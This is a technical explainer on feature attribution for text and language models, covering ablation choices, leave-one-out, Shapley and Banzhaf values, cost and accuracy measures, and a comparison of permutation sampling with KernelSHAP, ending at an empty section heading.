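# The cost and accuracy of feature attribution methods for text models

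## Attribution scores, their cost and their accuracy

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. For a text model, the parts may be words, sentences or whole documents. A user might use the scores to find the clauses behind a particular statement in a model's summary of a contract or, if they suspect that a retrieved web page has hijacked the model's answer, to identify the page.

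Most attribution methods rerun the model on copies of the input with some parts missing and compare the results. Each rerun takes computation, and a document of 100 sentences has 2^100 subsets of sentences, roughly 10^30, which is far too many to try. Methods therefore differ in which copies they try and what they compute from the results. Some replace most of the reruns with something that takes less computation, such as the model's gradients, its attention weights or a second model trained in advance.

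*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two senses of "attribution". Corroborative attribution finds text that supports a statement, while contributive attribution finds the text that caused the model to produce it. If a model misreads a sentence and asserts something false, a contributive method should point to the misread sentence, but a corroborative method may find nothing because the document doesn't support the claim. The methods described here are contributive.

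### Sources, ablations and the value function

A source is a part of the input that receives a score. It can be as small as a token (a word or word fragment that a language model reads as one unit) or as large as a document. The person running the attribution chooses the size. Smaller sources locate an influence more precisely, but there are more of them to test.

An ablation removes some of the sources before the model runs. With d sources, it can be written as a vector v of d entries, 1 for each source kept and 0 for each source removed. The value function f maps v to a number that measures the model's output on the ablated input. The notation f(S), where S is the set of kept sources, is often easier to use. Each run of the model on an ablated input is called a model evaluation and gives one value of f.

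For a classifier, a model that sorts texts into classes, f(S) is usually the probability of one class or the logarithm of that probability. The class must stay the same throughout. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) use the class that the model predicts on the full input and measure its probability as words are removed, even if another class becomes more probable.

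A language model produces a text, and two texts do not subtract to give a number. The usual solution is to take the response R that the model generated from the full input and ask how probable the same response becomes after an ablation:

f(v) = log p(R | ablated context, query) = Σ_t log p(r_t | ablated context, query, r_1 … r_(t−1))

Here r_t is the t-th token of the response. Every term conditions on the original earlier tokens, so the model generates nothing new, and a single forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) gives the whole sum. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) insists on keeping the original response fixed, because a test that regenerates it after each ablation measures something different. One can also score a single sentence or token in a long response, which raises other problems.

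The scale of f is also a choice. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the logit of the response's probability, log(p/(1−p)), because a linear function can give values outside the 0 to 1 range of a probability. Moving p from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 2.4 to the logit but only 0.095 to the log-probability, so effects near certainty weigh much more on the logit scale.

### Ways of removing text

Text has no natural zero value to represent a missing word, and there are several ways to remove one. The simplest is to delete the tokens and close the gap, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues do with whole sentences. Deletion shifts every later token to a new position and can require retokenizing the text; *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) gives both as reasons to avoid it. Replacing the word with a filler, such as a padding token or a vector of zeros, keeps the positions unchanged, but the model's output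 then depends on the choice of filler. *DeltaTrace* (2026) uses the end-of-sequence token. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) prefers padding tokens because tokens that mark the start or end of a sequence can act as attention sinks, which collect attention regardless of the surrounding text.

The other method leaves the text in place but stops the model from attending to it. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, information passes between tokens only through attention, a step in which each position takes a weighted average over other positions. If a mask sets the weight on a token to zero for every other position in every layer, the effect on the rest of the computation is the same as deleting the token, except that the remaining tokens keep their old position numbers. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) zeroes the weights only at the point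 where the model predicts the target token. The paper acknowledges that this is an approximation, because the text in between already contains information from the masked part.

These choices change f, and so they change the scores. Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of two text encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, on sentence inference (SNLI) and on the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2). They then removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens at random, using five different methods. Each method removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy came from the manner of removal. Masking the attention and substituting the encoders' own mask token did best. On SST-2, using the zero vector left BERT's accuracy up to 10.45 points lower than using the mask token did, and deleting the tokens left RoBERTa's accuracy up to 4.72 points lower than masking the attention did. Filling the gaps with words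 drawn from a language model and averaging the predictions was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

Those are small classifiers from 2021, and it is less clear how large the differences are for current models. *Jacobian Scopes* reran its comparison of attribution methods on LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models with padding tokens in place of zeros. Its own method remained best or tied for best in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and its rank relative to the baselines did not change on LLaMA and Qwen. This is some evidence that rankings of methods are stable, but it is little evidence about the scores of individual tokens, which could change a good deal without changing the average.

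The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes three ways to fill in a missing feature: with a fixed reference, with values drawn regardless of the remaining features, or with values that are plausible given those features. The last two give different Shapley values (defined below) unless the features are independent, and the words in a sentence are far from independent. Deciding how to remove a feature is harder for methods that need to suppress a token by degrees. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) uses a continuous attention mask for this and notes that the field has no agreed method.

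### LOO, Shapley and Banzhaf values

Even when f is fixed, a source's effect depends on which other sources are present. The marginal contribution of source i to a set S is f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S). Most attribution methods estimate one of three summaries of these contributions.

The leave-one-out (LOO) score uses only the full input. With N for the set of all sources,

LOO_i = f(N) − f(N without i)

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages over every order in which the sources could arrive. Start from an input with no sources, add them one at a time in random order, and record how much f changes when i arrives. The average change is

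Shapley_i = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · (f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S))

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i.

The Banzhaf value turns up as a regression coefficient. Keep each source with probability 1/2, independently of the others, record f, repeat many times, and fit a linear function of v to the results by least squares. Because the entries of v are independent, the coefficient of source i is the covariance of v_i with f divided by the variance of v_i. The variance is 1/4. The covariance is 1/4 of the gap between the average of f with i present and the average with i absent. The coefficient is therefore exactly that gap, which equals

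Banzhaf_i = (1 / 2^(d−1)) · Σ_S (f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S))

with the sum again over all sets without i. The scores in *ContextCite* are close relatives of this quantity: the method samples ablations uniformly and fits a line to the logit of the response's probability. Its regression also pushes small coefficients to zero, so the result is a shrunken version of the Banzhaf value.

LOO, Shapley and Banzhaf scores are all weighted averages of the same marginal contributions. LOO puts all the weight on the set of all other sources. Shapley gives each set size the same total weight, from the empty set to the full one. Banzhaf gives each set the same weight, and because most sets are of middling size, the score mainly reflects inputs with about half the text missing. For a document of 98 sentences, the number of other sentences present averages 48.5 with a standard deviation of about 5, so nearly empty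 and nearly full documents get very little weight.

The three scores are equal if f is additive, meaning that each source adds a fixed amount whatever other sources are present, but they can differ when sources interact. Suppose three passages each state the answer to a question, and f is 1 if the model keeps at least one of them and 0 otherwise. Removing one passage from the full set changes nothing, so every LOO score is 0. When passages are added in a random order, the first raises f from 0 to 1 and the others add nothing. Each passage comes first a third of the time, so every Shapley value is 1/3. The Banzhaf value averages a passage's effect over the four subsets of the other two passages. The passage changes f only when added to the empty subset, so every Banzhaf value is 1/4.

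If the question instead requires all three passages, as in a puzzle with one clue in each, the leave-one-out (LOO) scores rise to 1 and the other two quantities do not change.

| | LOO | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one passage suffices | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| All three passages are necessary | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The LOO scores of zero in the first row correctly show that removing any one passage would not change the response, but they would be wrong as a measure of whether the passage was useful to the model. The second row shows that Shapley or Banzhaf values alone can't distinguish the redundant case from the fragile one. Shapley values always add up to f(N) − f(∅), here 1, a property called completeness. The Banzhaf values add up to 3/4, and the LOO scores add up to 0 in the redundant case and 3 in the fragile one.

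### Units of cost

The simplest way to measure an attribution method's compute is to count model evaluations. Leave-one-out (LOO) scores for d sources take d + 1 evaluations, one for the full input and one for each removal. Exact Shapley or Banzhaf values generally take 2^d, or 1,048,576 for 20 sources, so practical methods use sampling. The count does not depend on hardware, but some evaluations take more compute than others.

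Counting floating-point operations (FLOPs) accounts for the size of the model and the length of the input. A forward pass through a model with P parameters on T tokens takes about 2PT FLOPs, roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter per token. By this rule, a 70-billion-parameter model reading 100 sentences of 50 tokens needs about 7 × 10^14 FLOPs for one pass, and about 7 × 10^16 for a full set of LOO scores. Doubling the length of the document doubles both the number of passes and the length of each, so LOO takes four times as many FLOPs. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) derives FLOP counts of this form for LOO and its approximations. The rule leaves out the comparison of every token with every other in the attention step, so it underestimates the FLOPs needed for very long inputs. A FLOP count also reflects savings that a count of evaluations misses, because two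 ablated inputs that begin with the same text can share the computation for that text.

Methods that use gradients need backward passes, which carry derivatives from the output back to the input. If the method computes gradients only for the input, not the parameters, a backward pass takes about as many FLOPs as a forward pass, but the intermediate results have to stay in memory. Hase and colleagues count forward and backward passes together and typically allow each method 1,000 per explanation. Liaw and colleagues instead state their bounds in "evaluation calls", which compute higher derivatives along with the output. Each call takes more compute than a forward pass, by a factor that grows as the permitted error shrinks.

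GPU-seconds, the time graphics processors spend on the task, are the closest measure of what a user pays. But they depend on the machine, the batch size and the quality of the code, so figures from different papers are rarely comparable. Liu and colleagues report both GPU-seconds and theoretical FLOPs, which seems sensible.

Some methods do extra computation in advance to reduce the computation needed for each later example. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, run ablations on a set of training examples, learn from them how much to rely on each part of the model's attention, and then score new responses without further ablations. Whether this reduces total computation depends on how many examples are scored. If training took 100,000 evaluations and saved 32 on each later example, the savings would equal the training computation after 3,125 examples.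 The method would also have to be trained again for each new model.

### Measures of accuracy

When the exact values φ_i are feasible to compute, one can compare the estimates φ̂_i with them directly. The mean squared error is (1/d) Σ_i (φ̂_i − φ_i)². A stricter criterion is the largest single error, max_i |φ̂_i − φ_i|, which Liaw and colleagues bound for LOO. If only the order of the sources matters, the Spearman correlation compares ranks; without ties it is 1 − 6 Σ_i δ_i² / (d(d² − 1)), where δ_i is the difference between the two ranks of source i. With more than about 20 sources, the "exact" Shapley values are usually estimates from a very large sample, so an error measured against them includes their own error.

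Agreement between random seeds can be measured without a reference, by running a sampling method twice with different seeds and correlating the two sets of scores. Low agreement shows that the budget was too small. Scores can still be inaccurate when agreement is high, because a method that gave every document the same scores would have perfect agreement.

Recovery measures how well the estimated scores identify the few sources with the highest true scores. The top-k overlap is |T_k(φ̂) ∩ T_k(φ)| / k, where T_k is the set of the k highest-scored sources. Liu and colleagues instead find the m sources whose true LOO scores are statistical outliers and compute the average precision of the estimated ranking. If the ranking places these sources at ranks r_1 < r_2 < … < r_m, the average precision is (1/m) Σ_j j/r_j. For example, two important sources at ranks 1 and 4 give (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75.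 The mean average precision is the mean of this value over many examples.

Other measures skip the reference values and go back to the model. The top-k drop is the fall in the response's log-probability when the k highest-scored sources go:

top-k drop = log p(R | full context, query) − log p(R | context without the top k, query)

For classifiers, the older counterpart is comprehensiveness, which is how much the predicted class's probability falls when the top-scored words are removed. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only those words are kept, so a low value is good, unlike for comprehensiveness.

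The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the whole set of scores. Draw m random ablations v^(1), …, v^(m), predict the effect of each by adding up the scores of the sources it keeps, and compute

LDS = Spearman correlation of f(v^(j)) with Σ_i φ̂_i v_i^(j), over j = 1, …, m

None of these measures is neutral between the three quantities. No method can beat LOO on the top-1 drop, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge in *ContextCite*, because LOO tries every single removal and picks the one with the largest effect. At larger k, other methods can beat it. In a document made up of the three redundant passages and seven irrelevant sentences, all ten LOO scores are 0, so the top three by LOO are a random draw, with a 1 in 120 chance of being the right three. Shapley values rank the right three first, and removing them takes f from 1 to 0. But the top-1 and top-2 drops are 0 for every method,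 so a study that stopped at k = 2 would show no difference between them.

Liu and colleagues measure recovery against the model's own LOO scores, which suits their aim of approximating LOO with less computation. But recovery doesn't measure how accurately a method estimates Shapley values. When sources overlap in content, a perfect Shapley estimate could score lower than a rough LOO estimate.

LDS, by contrast, favors methods that fit a linear model to random ablations. If the test ablations keep each source with probability 1/2, the sum of scores that predicts f with the least squared error uses Banzhaf values as its scores, so these methods are trained on a task very close to the test. The match is not exact because LDS compares ranks, while the fit minimizes squared error. A user who wants to know the effect of removing one sentence has little reason to care about documents missing half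 their sentences. LDS also stays below 1 for any set of scores when interactions between sources put the ablations in an order that no sum of scores can reproduce. In the example with only the three passages, exact Shapley and exact Banzhaf values both reach an LDS of about 0.61 over the eight possible ablations, because no sum of scores can match a value that stops rising after the first passage.

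Hase and colleagues found the same effect in experiments that included methods that search for the set of words with the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness. A local search of this kind was the only method that consistently beat random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the one that does best on the measure. LIME, which fits a linear model to ablated inputs, lost to random search on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. Random search optimises the measure directly, if crudely, while LIME does not.

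Attribution methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median Spearman correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of the disagreement is estimation error, which more computation would reduce, but some arises because the methods measure different things, and more computation won't remove that part.

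### The objection from unusual inputs

A text with a third of its words missing is unlike most text in a model's training data. Critics of ablation have argued since before 2020 that the experiment therefore cannot show whether the model's confidence falls because information was lost or only because the input is unusual.

Hase and colleagues reject this version of the argument. They reply that, for a particular trained model, replacing the words unambiguously caused the prediction to change, and that a model trained on ablated inputs would be a different model. This seems right, and it is enough for a user who only wants to predict how the model will behave on ablated text.

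They object instead that people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from data, but on inputs unlike the training data, the output depends heavily on things nobody meant to explain, such as the random starting weights. Their example is a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Masking explains a prediction by comparing it with the model's output for the mask token alone. No training example contained that token, so one of the two outputs in every comparison is an artefact of the random starting weights.

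The study's proposed remedy is to train on ablated inputs. For each example in a training batch, a copy is added with the same label and most of the tokens removed at random. Accuracy on normal test data fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, while accuracy on ablated inputs rose by up to 22.9 points and the differences between ways of removing text nearly vanished. The explanations also looked worse, with comprehensiveness under random search falling on every dataset, by up to 24 points. This suggests that a good part of the high scores on ordinary models came from how easily odd inputs can make a model extremely confident.

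For a large language model this remedy is usually unavailable, because the person who wants the explanation seldom controls the training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes one exception, a diffusion language model. It learns to generate text by filling in masked positions, so the mask token has a learned meaning of "no information here". Models that generate from left to right have no such token, and zero vectors and padding tokens are unlike the inputs they were trained on. For these models, deleting whole sentences is probably the mildest intervention, since what remains is ordinary prose with a gap in the argument. The objection is strongest for removing single tokens and for ablations that remove most of the input, including many of those that Shapley values average over.

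### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

A separate criticism would apply even if every ablated input were natural and every score exact. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a user can infer about a model from the scores alone. Its theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness here means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on a baseline, which is a reference input or a distribution of reference inputs. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Shapley-based methods such as SHAP have both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

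The user wants to decide between two hypotheses about how the output behaves as one feature varies a little around its present value, for instance that the output rises or that it falls. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, in the worst case over all models that satisfy it. Sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it, in the worst case over all models that satisfy the second. For any test that uses only the scores of a complete and linear method, the theorem states

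specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss that ignores the model achieves equality. The conditions are that the feature varies over a continuous range, that the baseline reaches outside the small neighbourhood in question, and that the class of models is rich enough to contain certain piecewise linear functions. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition.

The proof uses the fact that a complete score depends on the model's behaviour at the baseline, far from the input. Whatever the model does near the input, changing the function elsewhere can give the score any value. One therefore cannot infer the model's behaviour near the input from the score alone.

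This is a worst-case result, and real training might avoid the bad models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether it does on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each, but not on text. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on the images.

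The theorem shows that methods satisfying two particular requirements leave a particular kind of question open. Secondhand accounts tend to overstate it. Sarpong and Commey, for example, describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Other impossibility results start from different assumptions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) derives one from a single group of correlated features in very simple functions, and adds a positive result for methods that score groups. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time.

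The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply as it stands to sources that are either kept or removed. They claim that the proof extends to discrete inputs with more than a few distinct values, but such a source has only two, with no small neighbourhood between them. The theorem also assumes completeness, which LOO scores and Banzhaf values lack. But the three passages show the same problem on a small scale. A Shapley value of 1/3 is compatible both with a response that would survive the loss of a passage and with one that would collapse, and so is the Banzhaf value of 1/4. Nguyen likewise finds that completeness and perturbation tests can disagree on language models.

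Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead deciding on the question first and then querying the model about it directly. For a model whose output cannot change faster than a rate L, they give a test of whether changing a feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε. With n evaluations, the test never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n. For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five evaluations give 92 percent. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and they estimate that testing ten features together takes roughly 20,000 for a little over 90 percent. For text, two evaluations determine whether the response depends on one given passage, and a third determines whether it depends on a given group. More are needed when the user doesn't know beforehand which passages or groups to test.

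## Estimating Shapley values by sampling

Most people who estimate Shapley values from a sample of subsets use permutation sampling or KernelSHAP. Permutation sampling averages each source's marginal contribution over random orders of the sources. KernelSHAP runs the model on randomly ablated inputs and recovers the scores by regression. For text, the sources are usually tokens, and L below stands for their number.

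### Permutation sampling

Draw a random order of the L tokens, add them in that order as in the definition of the Shapley value, and run the model after each step. The token that has just arrived gets the change in f as its credit. After m independent orders, the estimate for token i is the average of its credits:

φ̂_i = (1/m) Σ_j [f(P_j ∪ {i}) − f(P_j)]

where P_j is the set of tokens that came before i in the j-th order.

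Suppose a sentiment classifier reads the tokens "not", "bad" and "film", and f is the probability of a positive review. The values here are invented:

| Tokens kept | f | Tokens kept | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | not, bad | 0.7 |
| not | 0.4 | not, film | 0.4 |
| bad | 0.1 | bad, film | 0.1 |
| film | 0.6 | not, bad, film | 0.8 |

Adding the words in the order "not", "bad", "film" changes f from 0.5 to 0.4, then 0.7, then 0.8, so "not" gets −0.1, "bad" gets 0.3 and "film" gets 0.1. In the order "bad", "film", "not", f goes from 0.5 to 0.1, stays at 0.1, then rises to 0.8, so "bad" gets −0.4, "film" gets 0 and "not" gets 0.7. Averaging the two orders gives 0.30 for "not", −0.05 for "bad" and 0.05 for "film". Averaging all six orders gives the exact Shapley values, which are 0.267 for "not", −0.033 for "bad" and 0.067 for "film".

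Those two orders were a lucky draw. If both had started with "not", the averages would have been −0.10 for "not", 0.35 for "bad" and 0.05 for "film", which would have made "bad" the most favourable word in the review.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero over repeated draws. The tokens before token i are exactly the set S in |S|! (L − |S| − 1)! of the L! possible orders. That fraction is the weight of S in the Shapley formula, so token i's expected credit in a single random order is its Shapley value. The credits in each order add up to f(N) − f(∅) because the intermediate values cancel, so the estimates are complete however few orders the user draws.

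With m sampled orders, the variance of the estimate is σ_i²/m, where σ_i² is the variance of token i's credit across orders. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many orders. In the example, σ is about 0.40 for "not" and "bad", whose effects depend on each other, and 0.05 for "film". With 25 orders, the standard error for "not" is about 0.08, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about 1,600 orders.

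Adding the L tokens in one order takes L + 1 evaluations of f, since the value after adding one token is also the value before adding the next. All orders share the empty and full inputs, so m orders take m(L − 1) + 2 evaluations, or 2,477 for 100 tokens and 25 orders.

A worst-case guarantee takes far more orders. If f lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, shows that m = (2/ε²) ln(2L/δ) orders are enough to bring all L errors below ε with probability 1 − δ. For 100 tokens and ε = δ = 0.05, this is about 6,600 orders, or 660,000 evaluations. Real credits vary much less than the bound allows, but small Shapley values are still hard to estimate. If f jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as more than half the tokens are present, each token causes the jump in 1 of every L orders. Its Shapley value is therefore 1/L, and the standard error of the estimate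 is roughly √(L/m) times that value. With 100 tokens and 25 orders, the standard error is twice the Shapley value. Reducing it to a tenth of the value takes 10,000 orders, or about a million evaluations.

In most texts, a few tokens are influential and many hardly matter. A modest sample can identify the influential tokens, but the order of the others remains mostly noise.

### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee introduced KernelSHAP in 2017. It draws random subsets S_1, …, S_m, runs the model once on each, and chooses the scores φ that minimise

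Σ_k [f(S_k) − f(∅) − Σ_(i in S_k) φ_i]²

under the constraint that the scores add up to f(N) − f(∅). The probability of drawing a given subset S is proportional to the Shapley kernel,

(L − 1) / [C(L, |S|) · |S| · (L − |S|)]

where C(L, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The formula divides by zero for the empty and full sets, which amounts to giving them infinite weight. The f(∅) term and the sum constraint take care of both by making the fit exact at these two inputs.

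Since there are C(L, k) subsets of size k, the chance of drawing size k is proportional to 1/(k(L − k)). Samples are therefore more likely to keep very few tokens or nearly all of them. With 100 tokens, about 20 percent of the samples keep or remove a single token, about 59 percent keep or remove at most ten, and 0.4 percent keep exactly 50. With the uniform sampling used for Banzhaf values, almost every sample would keep close to 50 tokens.

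Lundberg and Lee proved that fitting all the subsets with these weights gives the exact Shapley values. In the three-token example, the kernel gives all six subsets of one or two tokens the same weight, 1/3, and the scores have to add up to 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A one-token subset gives a direct estimate of that token's score. With only "not", f is 0.4, which is 0.1 below its value for the empty input, so the estimate for "not" is −0.1. A two-token subset gives an estimate for the missing token. With "bad" and "film", f is 0.1, so their scores should add up to 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, which leaves 0.7 for "not".

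The six subsets give two estimates for each word: −0.1 and 0.7 for "not", −0.4 and 0.4 for "bad", and 0.1 twice for "film". Their averages are 0.3, 0 and 0.1, which add up to 0.4 instead of the required 0.3. Least squares corrects this by subtracting a third of the excess from each average, which gives the exact Shapley values of 0.267, −0.033 and 0.067.

Now suppose the sample has only three subsets: "not" alone, "bad" alone, and "not" with "film". They give one estimate for "not", two for "bad" and none for "film". The fitted values are −0.1 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 0.4 for "film", which gets the remainder under the constraint because it has no estimate of its own. The calculation takes five evaluations, one for each subset and two for the empty and full inputs.

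In permutation sampling, a token's error depends only on how much its own credit varies between orders. "Film" in this example never gets more than 0.1 in any order, and a token that changes nothing gets exactly 0. In KernelSHAP's regression, interactions between other tokens add noise to every score, so a token with no effect can get a sizeable score by chance. However, each KernelSHAP evaluation contributes to all L scores, while an evaluation in permutation sampling contributes to at most two.

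KernelSHAP also needs at least L − 1 distinct subsets. With fewer, there are fewer equations than free scores, so many sets of scores fit the sample perfectly and the software needs another rule to select one. Above this minimum, the estimate still has some bias for a finite sample, but the bias disappears as the sample grows.

A user can estimate the sampling error without reference values. For permutation sampling, the user computes the standard deviation of each token's credits across the m sampled permutations and divides it by √m. For KernelSHAP, *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, returns a standard deviation with each score and details of how the estimates converged.

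### Samples and evaluations

Permutation sampling and Kernel SHAP both have a setting for the number of samples, but a sample is a permutation in the first and a run of the model in the second. Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, calls this setting `n_samples` in both methods, with a default of 25 permutations for Shapley Value Sampling and 50 model runs for Kernel SHAP. The SHAP library also counts model runs, and its automatic setting is 2,048 plus twice the number of features. Google Cloud's sampled Shapley method accepts between 1 and 50 permutations.

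For a text of 100 tokens these settings lead to very different amounts of computation:

| Tool and method | Budget | Model evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Captum, permutation sampling | 25 permutations | about 2,500 |
| Captum, KernelSHAP | 50 evaluations | about 50 |
| SHAP, KernelSHAP | 2,248 evaluations | about 2,250 |
| Google Cloud, permutation sampling | 1 to 50 permutations | about 100 to 5,000 |

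Someone who switches to Captum's regression-based method from the other one and keeps the default number of samples gets about a fiftieth of the evaluations, which is too few for the regression to have a unique solution. If a paper reports "25 samples" without naming the unit, the number of evaluations is uncertain by a factor of L.

### The 2023 stability study

Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, measured how much the scores depend on the random seed. They explained BERT classifiers' predictions on 500 examples from each of two datasets, Yelp-Polarity (positive or negative reviews) and MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither). They replaced removed tokens with padding tokens, ran each method with five seeds, and compared the runs in pairs.

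In the results below, "top 5" is the average number of tokens that two runs share among their five highest-scored tokens, and "top 10" is the same count for their ten highest. Time is in seconds per example.

| Dataset and method | Spearman | Top 5 | Top 10 | Squared error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.45 | 0.00 | 1.92 |
| Yelp, KernelSHAP, 200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 2.47 | 0.82 | 3.47 |
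| Yelp, KernelSHAP, 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 4.38 | 0.03 | 33.40 |
| Yelp, KernelSHAP, 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 6.93 | 0.01 | 123.29 |
| Yelp, 25 permutations | 0.84 | 3.41 | 7.02 | 0.01 | 183.72 |
| MNLI, KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.06 | 0.97 | 3.41 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| MNLI, KernelSHAP, 200 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 4.37 | 0.07 | 2.04 |
| MNLI, KernelSHAP, 2,000 | 0.52 | 3.19 | 6.09 | 0.03 | 20.39 |
| MNLI, KernelSHAP, 8,000 | 0.76 | 4.08 | 7.74 | 0.01 | 89.48 |
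| MNLI, 25 permutations | 0.75 | 3.54 | 7.46 | 0.02 | 128.07 |

Yang and colleagues describe 25, 200 and 2,000 as the typical sample sizes in the literature. At 200 samples on Yelp, two runs of KernelSHAP shared about one of their top five tokens, so a user shown only these tokens would have seen two largely different explanations of the same prediction. Even at 2,000 samples, the two runs shared fewer than half of their top five.

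The squared error column would not have revealed the unstable rankings. On Yelp, the error was lowest, 0.00, for KernelSHAP with 25 samples, which had the least stable ranking of all. The individual scores are so small that large disagreements about their order barely change the squared error. If a total effect of 1 is spread over 100 tokens, the average score is 0.01, and an error as large as the score itself has a square of 0.0001, which rounds to zero in the table. The jump to 0.82 at 200 samples probably has a different cause. Least squares is most erratic when there are about as many equations (samples) as unknowns (tokens), and some Yelp reviews are around 200 tokens long.

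On both datasets, stability fell as the inputs got longer, as the variance calculation predicts for a fixed number of evaluations. A longer text divides the total effect among more tokens, so the scores are closer together and the same amount of noise reorders more of them. In permutation sampling, the same number of evaluations also covers fewer complete permutations when the text is longer.

On Yelp, permutation sampling with 25 permutations had a much higher Spearman correlation than KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples (0.84 against 0.63), but a slightly lower top-5 overlap (3.41 against 3.73). Permutation sampling was more consistent mainly about the many unimportant tokens, which fits with KernelSHAP's regression adding random amounts to the scores of tokens that have almost no effect. This extra consistency is of little use to someone who only wants the most influential words.

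### Correcting the comparison for cost

With 25 samples on Yelp, permutation sampling had a correlation of 0.84 and KernelSHAP 0.04, but the comparison is meaningless because 25 samples meant 25 evaluations for KernelSHAP and 25 × L for permutation sampling. KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples is the nearest match in running time, though it was still faster, taking 123 seconds against 184 on Yelp and 89 against 128 on MNLI. At these settings, the correlations on MNLI were practically equal (0.76 and 0.75), and KernelSHAP had the higher overlap in both the top 5 and the top 10.

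A comparison by number of evaluations is harder because Yang and colleagues don't report L, but one can estimate the number from the running times. KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples took about 15 milliseconds per evaluation on Yelp and 11 on MNLI. At the same speeds, the 25 permutations would take about 11,900 evaluations on Yelp and 11,450 on MNLI, which implies about 460 to 480 tokens per text. That can't be the real text length for MNLI, whose sentence pairs are usually a few dozen tokens long.

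The overlaps also give a rough estimate of text length. Two random rankings of L tokens share an average of k²/L tokens in their top k. KernelSHAP with 25 samples was close to random, and its overlaps imply about 26 to 29 tokens per text on MNLI and 58 to 69 on Yelp. The true averages are probably higher, because any real agreement between runs raises the overlap and short texts count more in this calculation. At these lengths, 25 permutations would take at least roughly 700 evaluations on MNLI and 1,500 on Yelp.

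Padding could explain why the estimates are so far apart. Software often pads every text to a fixed length, commonly 512 tokens for BERT, and Captum treats each position as a separate feature unless the user supplies a mask that groups them. Most steps in a permutation would then replace one padding token with another, which uses a model evaluation without changing the input. If KernelSHAP ran on the same padded inputs, it also had to fit hundreds of useless scores, and the study understates how stable the method can be.

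Slower processing could be another cause. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a dissertation that includes the 2023 study, Yang (2026) calls the sequential updates of permutation sampling an efficiency bottleneck. But the order determines all the subsets in advance, so they can be run in batches, and Captum has an option for this.

If the second estimate is closer to the truth, permutation sampling was about as stable on MNLI as KernelSHAP was with roughly ten times as many evaluations. If the first is closer, KernelSHAP did as well with fewer. The published figures aren't enough to tell which, so they don't prove that either estimator is more efficient. They do support the weaker claim that, with the software of 2023, a stable ranking of the tokens in a review took minutes per example on an A100 graphics processor, for a model tiny by present standards. Improved sampling schemes and regressions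 have since reduced the number of evaluations, and Yang and colleagues addressed the problem by training a second model to predict the scores.

The paper's introduction gives KernelSHAP's time as about 183 seconds per Yelp example, but the table lists 183.72 seconds for permutation sampling. The dissertation repeats both figures. The table is more likely to be right, because its KernelSHAP times rise roughly in proportion to the number of samples, from 33 seconds at 2,000 samples to 123 at 8,000, and none of them is 183 seconds.

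Feldhus, Schwarzenberg and Möller (2021) published more than 200,000 precomputed explanations of text classifiers in *Thermostat*, using several methods, so that other researchers would not have to repeat the computation. The collection took over 10,000 GPU-hours to produce, an average of roughly 180 GPU-seconds per explanation.

### TokenSHAP

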